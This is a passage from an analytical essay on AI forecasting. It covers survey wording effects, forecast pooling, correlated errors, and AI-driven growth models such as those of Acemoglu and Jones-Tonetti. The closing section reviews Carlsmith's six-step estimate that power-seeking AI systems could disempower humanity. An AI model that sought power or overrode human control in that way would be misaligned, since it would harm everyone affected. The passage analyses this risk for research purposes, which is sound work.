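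These dates are no longer current, since the respondents gave them three years ago. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* on the methodology described the results as coming soon.

### How much of the variance comes from wording

We can roughly estimate from the answers how much of the variance comes from the question's wording. Among people who gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the average was 34.7 percent when the question was about tasks and 12.3 percent when it was about occupations. If the two wordings are weighted equally, each average is 11.2 points from the midpoint, so the variance between wordings is 11.2², or about 125.

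Individual answers varied far more. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile was 4 to 75 percent for tasks and 0 to 30 percent for occupations. If the answers followed a bell curve, those ranges would correspond to standard deviations of about 34.3 and 14.5 points, and the average variance within each wording would be about 693. Wording would then account for 125 / (125 + 693), or about 15 percent, of the total variance. This is only an approximation, because the real answers are more lopsided than a bell curve.

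Wording therefore explains a fairly small part of the differences between individual researchers, but much more of the difference between headline dates. Averaging over hundreds of people cancels most of their individual differences, but not the effect of the wording they all saw. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion here as undefined or unstable, rather than divided.

Readers often see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the task date, one gave both, and 13 gave neither.

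### Wording and the risk of extinction

Wording had a smaller effect on the researchers' estimates of catastrophe. The team randomly assigned respondents to three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance was 47 percent when the question asked about any future AI advances, 51 percent when it asked about human inability to control advanced AI, and 41 percent when it asked about AI advances within the next 100 years. The median was 10 percent for the question about losing control and 5 percent for the other two. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the outcome should not be more likely from loss of control than from AI advances overall.

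The public's answers can be much less stable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 study in which the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the wording. The median was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages, so it must have been about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X". The second group had also seen examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so the format may not be the only cause.

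AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would react this way, and it knows of only one study that found the effect. It also argues that someone who means a tiny probability but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, although they had presumably had more practice with small probabilities. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not replace a test of both formats on AI researchers.

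### Who answers, and when

Two surveys that ask the same questions can produce different results because they reach different people or take place at different times. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shortened version of the Karger survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer questions about AI every month. The table compares the median answers of the economists in each survey.

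| | Karger survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 39.9% | 25% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth to 2030, all uncertainty included | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030, given rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, given rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, but their overall growth forecast for 2030 was the same. Economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so an extra 10 percentage points of probability raises the forecast by 0.1 points.

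The 54 economists in LEAP came from a panel of leading specialists in the economics of AI, while the 69 in the Karger survey also included specialists in growth and technology, and well-known economists from other fields. LEAP's members had been answering questions about AI for months. They also answered later, between 9 February and 2 March 2026, while the survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* began in October 2025.

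Karger and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the date. The general public's median for rapid progress was almost the same in both surveys, at 19 and 20 percent, while the superforecasters' rose from 10 to 15 percent. The choice of experts could explain this pattern, but so could news about AI, if experts and superforecasters follow it more closely than the public does.

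Weighting also affects the results. Before reweighting, the Karger survey's median for the late 2040s was 4.0 percent, the same as LEAP's. Combining professions has a similar effect, because economists made up 57 percent of the experts in the Karger survey but only 23 percent in LEAP. A median for "all experts" would therefore differ between the two surveys even if every profession answered identically in both.

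There was also a problem with how LEAP first asked about the scenarios. As titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the first wave did not ask for the probability of rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it does not. The correct answer to LEAP's question is then:

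0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The original report nevertheless presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, also misread the question. The institute corrected the report but defended the format, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge of whether it happened. It also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings.

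The Karger survey has some of the same difficulty. Its instructions were to consider both how capable AI would be in 2030 and how experts might disagree about that. The scenario probabilities therefore mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about future panellists, but the variance calculation counts both as beliefs about AI progress.

### How the pooling rule changes the spread

A *linear pool* combines forecasts by averaging their probability distributions. This is the same as choosing a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution, so the law of total variance applies:

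variance of the pool = average variance of the members + variance of the members' means

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2 percent and another expects 6 percent, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average variance within the forecasts is 1. The two means each lie 2 points from their midpoint, so the variance between them is 4. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 5, and disagreement accounts for 80 percent of it.

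Another rule averages the logarithms of the two probability densities and rescales the result. For a yes-or-no event, this means averaging the log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With these two forecasters, the rule produces a single bell curve centred on 4 percent. Its variance is 1 instead of 5, and disagreement contributes nothing to it. The probability of growth above 5 percent is 16 percent, compared with 42 percent in the linear pool, even though the individual forecasts are the same. Karger and colleagues' split between uncertainty and disagreement also depends on their use of a linear pool.

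For probabilities close to zero, the choice of pooling rule can matter even more. In an example from Adamczewski, one forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. The ordinary average is 5.5 percent, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2 percent. If the second forecaster lowers their estimate to 0.1 percent, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05 percent, but the log-odds average falls to 1.0 percent. Averaging log odds therefore makes sense only if there is good reason to trust the extreme forecast.

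Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time. The statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that averaging different calibrated forecasts in a linear pool always gives a miscalibrated one.

To see why, imagine an event with a 50 percent chance and two forecasters who each receive a separate clue. Each clue points the right way 80 percent of the time, whatever the other one shows. A forecaster whose clue points to "yes" correctly answers 80 percent. If both clues point to "yes", the linear pool also gives 80 percent, but the true probability is higher:

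(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

When both clues point to "no", the pool gives 20 percent and the true probability is 6 percent. The pool is too cautious because it treats the second clue as a repeat of the first. When both point to "yes", averaging the log odds would also give 80 percent. Adding them would give the correct 94 percent, but only because the clues are independent and the starting chance is even. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80 percent would be right. The best rule therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share and whether they are calibrated before pooling, since the extra width of a linear pool can help when its members are overconfident.

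The 2023 survey shows how much the pooling rule can matter. Grace and colleagues used a linear pool, while Adamczewski took the median probability for each year and combined the task and occupation answers with equal weight.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

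The combined forecast covers two questions with very different answers, but its 20 and 80 percent dates are 55 years apart instead of 79. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, so it gives a more confident forecast. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median improves on the linear pool. Averaging log odds was not practical because many respondents had given probabilities of 0 or 100 percent, and a single zero can make the combined probability zero. By contrast, changing the type of curve fitted to each person's answers made hardly any difference.

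### Why fifteen forecasts can count as two

Adding forecasts to an ensemble helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance v, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

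effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifteen forecasts with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 15 / 8, or about 1.9, independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts can never raise that number above 1 / ρ, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the same fifteen would be equivalent to about 6.3.

Correlated errors also make the spread of forecasts understate their error. If each forecast's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected variance among the forecasts is v × (1 − ρ), because an error they all share moves them together. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected variance among the forecasts is half the true error variance.

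Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of 2050 yet, since that would require many outcomes to compare them with. But it is probably well above zero, because forecasters read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, and some growth estimates derive from the same earlier work.

One remedy is to give related forecasts less weight. Suppose three growth forecasts are 1, 1 and 7 percent, and the first two come from the same model. With equal weights, their mean is 3 percent and their variance is 8. If each model gets half the weight, the mean rises to 4 percent and the variance to 9. Another option is to give more weight to people with better records, but the superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament had similar records by mid-2025.

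### What scored forecasts show about pooling

Averaging has one guaranteed benefit. For any set of numerical forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The average of several forecasts has a smaller squared error than the forecasts have on average, unless they all agree, but the gain can be small. If three people forecast benchmark scores of 10, 20 and 30 percent and the result is 50 percent, their average squared error is 967, and the squared error of their average is 900. Pooling removes the differences between the forecasts, but all three were too low, so their average is too low as well.

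Scored AI forecasts have had mixed results. In an exercise on AI progress in 2025, the pooled forecast was the median of each person's median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that this pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found the median mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The forecasters expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030.

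LEAP's forecasters did worse on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that performance outpaced most of their near-term expectations. If most members of a group forecast too low, their median is too low as well. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of forecasters can matter more than pooling their forecasts. Neither result shows whether pooling helped, which would require comparing the pooled forecast's error with individual members' errors.

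## Whether growth estimates differ in their formulas or in their inputs

Half of the fourteen growth estimates that Cunningham collected use or build on a single formula. Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to get 0.07 percentage points a year, and two French economists used it two months later to get 0.68. That tenfold gap comes entirely from inputs, so calling it structural uncertainty would exaggerate how much economists disagree about how an economy works. Forecasts of 18 or 30 percent growth must come from different formulas, because no inputs would make this one produce them.

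### A cost share times a saving

The formula rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose an economy spends $100 on all the tasks that produce its output, $5 of it on bookkeeping. If software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 percent, the economy can produce the same output for $99. If it spends the spare dollar too, it can produce about 1 percent more. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is bookkeeping's 5 percent share of costs times the 20 percent saving.

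Firms would also rearrange production to use more of the cheaper task. Hulten showed that economists can ignore this when changes are small. In a competitive economy, firms have already divided their spending so that the last dollar is worth the same on every task, and moving a little of it gains almost nothing. The effects of many small improvements therefore add up:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

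Acemoglu splits each of these terms in two:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of costs

The exposed share is 20 percent, from a study that counted work as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. The profitable share, meaning the part of the exposed work that firms would find worth handing to AI, is 23 percent. The labour saving of 27 percent is the average of two studies, one with a 40 percent gain among analysts and one with a 14 percent gain in customer service. AI saves only on labour in this calculation, so Acemoglu also multiplies by labour's share of costs in the exposed tasks, 57 percent:

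0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.27 × 0.57 = 0.154

0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071

TFP is 0.71 percent higher after ten years, or 0.07 points a year. The arithmetic is correct, since the unrounded exposed share of 19.9 percent gives 0.70. Workers who produce 14 percent more per hour cut labour costs by 12 percent, not 14, but the difference is too small to matter here.

### Replacing the inputs one at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the labour share and changed the other three inputs.

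They raised the exposed share to 60 percent, using a study that looks at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They raised the profitable share to 50 percent because Acemoglu's 23 percent describes computer vision at the prices of the time. Using it for the next ten years assumes AI will get no cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, as one estimate found for computing, the profitable share reaches about 50 percent within the decade. If costs halve every year, it reaches about 80 percent.

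For the labour saving, they included a study that found a 56 percent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested too narrow a task. They also used the 25 percent gain that customer service workers reached after a few months, instead of the 14 percent gain in the first month that Acemoglu had used. These changes bring the average of the three studies to 40 percent.

| Input changed | From | To | Points a year after the change | Result multiplied by | Share of the gap (logarithms) |
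|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.07 | | |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 0.21 | 3.00 | 48% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 0.46 | 2.17 | 34% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 0.68 | 1.48 | 17% |

Measured in percentage points, each input's contribution depends on the order of the changes. The exposed share adds 0.14 points if it changes first, which is 23 percent of the gap, and 0.46 points if it changes last, which is 74 percent. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn a product into a sum:

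log(3.00 × 2.17 × 1.48) = log 3.00 + log 2.17 + log 1.48

Tripling the exposed share triples the result whatever the other inputs are, so its logarithm is the same in any order. The last column divides each logarithm by the total. (The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding.)

The two papers plainly disagree about future AI progress only in their estimates of the profitable share, which accounts for about a third of the gap. The exposed share accounts for nearly half, mostly because the papers' sources define exposure differently. Aghion and Bunel may overstate the gain by combining a broad definition with savings from studies of jobs where AI already worked well. However, all the studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so both papers' savings may be out of date.

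The 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel call their median estimate is the product of three values they chose. They considered exposed shares from 18.5 to 68 percent, profitable shares from 23 to 80 percent and labour savings from 27 to 40 percent. The labour saving they chose is at the top of its range, the exposed share is near the top and the profitable share is close to the middle. The midpoints would give 0.43 points a year, the lowest values 0.07 and the highest 1.24. The inputs they found defensible in mid-2024 therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of nearly twenty within one formula.

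They also estimated the effect without the formula, by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Growth rose by 1.3 points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the late 1990s. Those figures are for labour productivity, which rises more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. Cunningham reports a multiplier of about 1.5 for converting TFP growth to labour productivity growth, which raises their 0.68 to 1.0, in the middle of the historical range. Replacing the formula changed their estimate much less than changing the inputs had.

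*AI Economics* (2026) describes another such case. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's Claude models, uses the same formula with different inputs and gets 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

### The limits of the formula

If AI could do every task, every firm adopted it, and it eliminated labour costs, the first three inputs would each be 1. The gain would then be 0.57, or 5.7 points a year over a decade, so any higher forecast would require different equations.

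On a logarithmic scale, going from Acemoglu's 0.07 to the top of Aghion and Bunel's range covers 47 percent of the distance to *GATE*'s 30 percent growth, and going to the formula's ceiling covers 73 percent. Roughly a quarter to a half of the distance therefore requires a different formula, depending on how far one pushes the inputs. Subtracting ordinary growth from *GATE*'s figure hardly changes these proportions. The part that requires a different formula is not purely structural either, because some of it comes from the inputs to *GATE*'s own equations.

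The formula has no feedback, because the forecaster sets the amount of AI and the extra output from it does not fund more AI. The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel expect AI that automates the production of goods to raise productivity once, after which growth returns to its old rate, but AI that produces new ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound, although they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gains. The LessWrong post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones.

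Hulten's theorem also applies only to small changes. When a task becomes very cheap, its share of total costs changes, but the formula holds that share fixed. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how well other tasks can substitute for it.

### Growth through investment in *GATE*

The high growth in *GATE* comes from its loop between output and AI investment. This investment lets AI do more tasks and pays for running more copies of it, which the Epoch team calls digital workers. Unlike people, digital workers can be manufactured, so labour gradually becomes something an economy can accumulate like machinery. That removes the diminishing returns to investment, as in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios.

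Epoch's 30 percent growth estimate does not depend on AI automating discovery, although AI Frontiers groups Epoch with economists who ask what happens if it does. In *GATE*, investment improves chips and AI software, but productivity in the rest of the economy stays constant, and AI cannot automate the research that would raise it. *GATE* leaves out this automation partly because it would often produce growth that accelerates without limit, which the method used to solve the model cannot easily handle.

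One of the main inputs is the gap between the computing power at which automation begins and the amount needed for full automation. Between those two points, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore automates an eighth of the tasks that remained at the start if the gap is a factor of 10⁸, or a quarter if it is 10⁴.

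The other is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is always below 1 in *GATE*, so tasks AI cannot do hold back output. Even so, growth in *GATE* can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Another published result shows 12 percent growth at 40 percent automation. Slower growth despite more automation implies that the two results used different settings, so *GATE*'s results also depend heavily on its inputs.

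The main criticism of *GATE* is that a single planner makes the investment decisions, spending whatever maximises the welfare of the whole population over time. By this standard, the best investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, far more than anyone spent. Real companies would invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research, and the team acknowledges that this could bias growth estimates substantially upwards. Users can switch on a correction that lowers the return to research, and another that makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible.

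*GATE* also leaves out a possible shortage of training data, which would slow automation, and AI-driven research outside computing, which would speed up growth.

### Weak links in Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back output weak links and calculate how much they limit the gains from AI. If AI did a set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

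(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The table applies their equation to software, about 2 percent of US output, and to cognitive work, which they put at a third.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | Hulten's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely productive software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% | +2% |
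| Infinitely productive cognitive work | +19% | +50% | +238% | +33% |

Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent where the table has 19. The last column multiplies the cost share by a saving of 100 percent. The task-based formula gives too much growth when bottlenecks are strong and the set of automated tasks is fixed, although critics usually complain that it gives too little. With weaker bottlenecks, it does give far too little.

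Jones and Tonetti then let the set of automated tasks grow. Part of the economy's output goes into research, and new ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better. Firms switch a task to machines once that is cheaper. The resulting increase in output funds more research, which AI and other machines help to do. This model includes the research feedback that *GATE* omits, and still produces slow growth when its inputs come from historical data.

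They ran it with two sets of inputs. One matches American private business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

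The equations are identical in both columns. The input that separates them, θ, measures how strongly new ideas improve machines. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the long-run outcome depends on a number Φ, which with the other inputs at their chosen values is approximately:

Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × θ) / 3

Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Private business has a θ of 4.13 and a Φ of 0.95, while the computer industry has a θ of 9.96 and a Φ of 2.06. Raising θ for private business by 7 percent, to 4.4, would push its Φ above 1. The same formula can therefore produce steady or explosive growth depending on one input, although the two outcomes are often attributed to rival theories.

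But it would make little difference to a ten-year forecast. With a Φ of 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, close to Korinek and Suh's 18, but rises so slowly that it is still 2.5 percent in 2075. Jones and Tonetti also compared futures in which machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero. With the private business inputs, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

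The inputs are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each had been automated at various dates, a step they call heroic. If automation in private business had really been half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimate also depends on σ, which sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It is 2.2 if σ is 0.1 and 6.2 if σ is 0.5, because the model has to fit the same history. A modeller who changes σ should therefore also change the rate of machine improvement.

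The computer-industry run is more visibly flawed because it begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. The figures have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses an earlier version in which a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, while *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, July 2026) cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario.

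Coey's main criticism is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks alike, but companies would direct their research at a task that holds back the whole economy because automating it would be very profitable. The model also has no separate category for AI research that improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that grows through its own investment. Its inputs come from decades of data, but recent AI may have changed how easily researchers find new ideas. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

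Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. These two positions are compatible. Much of the dispute is over when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which is a question about AI progress.

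Jones and Tonetti's model and *GATE* are more alike than their results suggest. Both combine tasks with the same type of equation and an elasticity below 1. A clear structural difference is that Jones and Tonetti fix investment in machinery at 20 percent of output, whereas *GATE*'s planner invests more when AI raises the return on investment. Measuring how much of the gap in results comes from this difference would require running each model on the other's inputs.

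### Official estimates with a common ancestor

The International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD all forecast modest gains from AI, as Acemoglu does. According to Cunningham's notes, the first three borrowed heavily from Acemoglu's work, so their forecasts are not independent confirmation of his.

The IMF study used Acemoglu's framework and his values of 19.9, 23 and 27 percent as its main parameters for Europe. It also ran scenarios with other evidence on which tasks AI can automate. Its headline gain is about 1 percent over five years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.71 percent over ten. Part of the difference in annual growth comes from the shorter period. Spread over five years, Acemoglu's gain would be 0.14 points a year, compared with the IMF's 0.2.

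The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also multiplies the affected share by the cost saving. Its own estimate of exposure is 40 percent of labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's value. It keeps the profitable share of 23 percent and assumes a cost saving that rises from 25 to 40 percent. Multiplying exposure, the profitable share and the final cost saving (0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40) gives 3.7 percent, the same as its forecast of the total gain by 2075.

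The ECB estimate also uses Acemoglu's framework, but with new exposure scores that GPT-4 assigned to 16,937 tasks. The result for the euro area is about 0.3 points a year, four times Acemoglu's figure for the United States. The OECD estimate departs further from Acemoglu's framework. The OECD economists follow him in the first of two steps and estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to their paper's abstract, which himaginary (2025) reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か?* on a Japanese economics blog. According to Cunningham, the second step adds the links between industries.

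| Estimate | Taken from Acemoglu | Changed | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, Europe | Framework and main inputs | Five-year period, alternative evidence on exposure | 0.2 |
| Penn Wharton, US | Framework and profitable share | Exposure, labour saving, pace of adoption | 0.15 |
| ECB, euro area | Framework | Exposure, adjustments for each country's readiness | 0.3 |
| OECD | First step of the framework | Links and shifts between industries | 0.3–0.9 |

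If the 23 percent is too low, as Aghion and Bunel argue, then the estimates from Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton are all too low for the same reason. Replacing it with 50 percent would more than double the product in each case. Because their errors are correlated, the official estimates provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. They also could not have shown a large effect from automated research, because their shared framework doesn't include it.

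Higher estimates also draw on earlier ones. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and a 2023 paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and then calculated the effects on output and inflation. Because it assumed the productivity gain, its forecast is not independent evidence for Goldman's.

Sharing a formula does not make forecasts wrong, and the ECB and Penn Wharton did collect new evidence on exposure. But exposure is an input to the formula. The forecasts' agreement that AI's contribution will be small also depends on the formula itself, and reusing the formula did not test it.

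### Observations that would separate the models

Wages could show whether AI is confined to easy tasks. AI Frontiers suggests comparing copywriters with nurses, teachers and tradespeople. If copywriters' wages fall while the others' stay steady, Acemoglu's low estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI looks right. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into harder work. Adoption in health care and other regulated industries would similarly test the estimated share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate.

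Researchers could use spending data to estimate how strong the bottlenecks are. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, a task's share of total spending is proportional to the ratio of its output to the whole economy's output, raised to the power (σ − 1) / σ. If AI makes translation so cheap that this ratio doubles, translation's share of spending falls by 80 percent when σ is 0.3 and by about 20 percent when σ is 0.75, but rises when σ is above 1. Researchers would have to follow a fixed set of tasks, because the total share of spending that goes to AI can rise just from AI taking over more tasks.

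To test for automated discovery, AI Frontiers proposes checking whether research output begins to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May 2026 it found no clear upturn in patents per researcher, no narrowing of pay gaps between occupations, and AI adoption below 10 percent in most industries. These data favoured the low forecasts at the time, but they lag behind the technology, and the high forecasts are for later years.

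Some of the inputs can soon be checked against actual growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is above 6 percent by 2030 if all machines improve as fast as computers, and close to 2 percent if they improve at their historical pace. *GATE*'s high-growth results also involve spending on computing power that may exceed 10 percent of world output. That spending would be visible in company accounts before its effects appeared in productivity. It could take much longer to learn whether some tasks will always need people, because if machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth will look the same either way until about the end of the century.

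## How correlated inputs change the total and the shares

Acemoglu's formula multiplies an exposed share, a profitable share and a saving on labour. If AI improves faster than expected, all three will probably be higher, because better AI can do more tasks, is worth using on more of them and saves more on each. The three inputs are therefore correlated, and a modeller who draws them independently in a simulation will misjudge both how uncertain the forecast is and how much of that uncertainty comes from each input.

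Inputs can also be correlated because they are fitted to the same data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the strength of bottlenecks and the pace of machine improvement must together fit economic history, so drawing them separately would produce many combinations that contradict it.

### The effect on the total

Suppose a forecast is the sum of two inputs, each with a variance of 1. If their correlation is ρ, then:

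variance of the sum = 2 + 2ρ

The variance is 2 if the inputs are independent and 3 if their correlation is 0.5. It falls to 1 if the correlation is −0.5, because a high value of one input tends to offset a low value of the other.

Correlation between inputs changes the average of their product but not of their sum. For example, the model of Korinek and colleagues multiplies three inputs, giving 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 in the extreme one. A modeller could choose between each input's two values by tossing a separate coin for each input or one coin for all three.

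| | Three separate tosses | One toss for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.077 | 0.126 |
| Standard deviation | 0.068 | 0.114 |
| Chance of the highest product, 0.24 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

Each input has the same possible values and probabilities in both columns. Linking the inputs raises the average by more than 60 percent and makes the highest outcome four times as likely.

### Chains of probabilities

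The effect can be much larger when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. Each step has a 90 percent chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in a safe one, and the two worlds are equally likely.

Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, which is about 1.6 percent. The true probability is the average over the two worlds:

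(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 = 26.6%

The forecaster can reach the same answer by multiplying, but only if each probability accounts for the steps before it. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 50 to 90 percent. The chance of the second step is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of every step so far |
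|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 90% | 26.6% |

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact joint probability, however strongly the events are correlated. But it is psychologically difficult for a forecaster to imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened and then judge how likely the next one is.

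### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), whose structure Froolow rebuilt, is the best-known AI risk estimate of this kind. It gives probabilities for six steps by 2070. The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do.

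| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
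| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. A note from May 2022 raises the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith conditions each step on the ones before it. For example, he thinks trillion-dollar damage becomes much more likely once the second and third steps hold, because developers are then probably building dangerous systems that some of them will want to use. But he warns that people may not adjust enough for earlier steps, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

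In Carlsmith's sensitivity test, using low-end values for every step gave about 1 percent, and using high-end values gave about 40 percent. Drawing the values at random narrowed the range somewhat, but Carlsmith notes that these draws miss some correlations. A person who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all of them, but independent draws seldom put all six steps at the same end of their ranges.

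Nate Soares thinks the multiplication made Carlsmith's answer far too low. His main complaint, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50 percent. With n steps, the answer is then near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the results for six steps (about 1.5 percent) and three steps (12.5 percent). The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

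Soares recommends making the later probabilities much more extreme. If the first one or two surprising steps happen, some underlying force is probably driving the whole sequence, as the dangerous world does in the example above. The bias seems to affect his own estimates. He put the risk of the same catastrophe at 77 percent using a three-step version of the argument and at 69 percent using all six steps.

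Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require many separate things to happen. For example, being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, is improbable because it combines three unlikely events. If one factor drives several steps, he would make that factor a separate step and estimate its probability. His candidates included very rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society's response. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives, so he thought doubts about the two could reasonably be independent.

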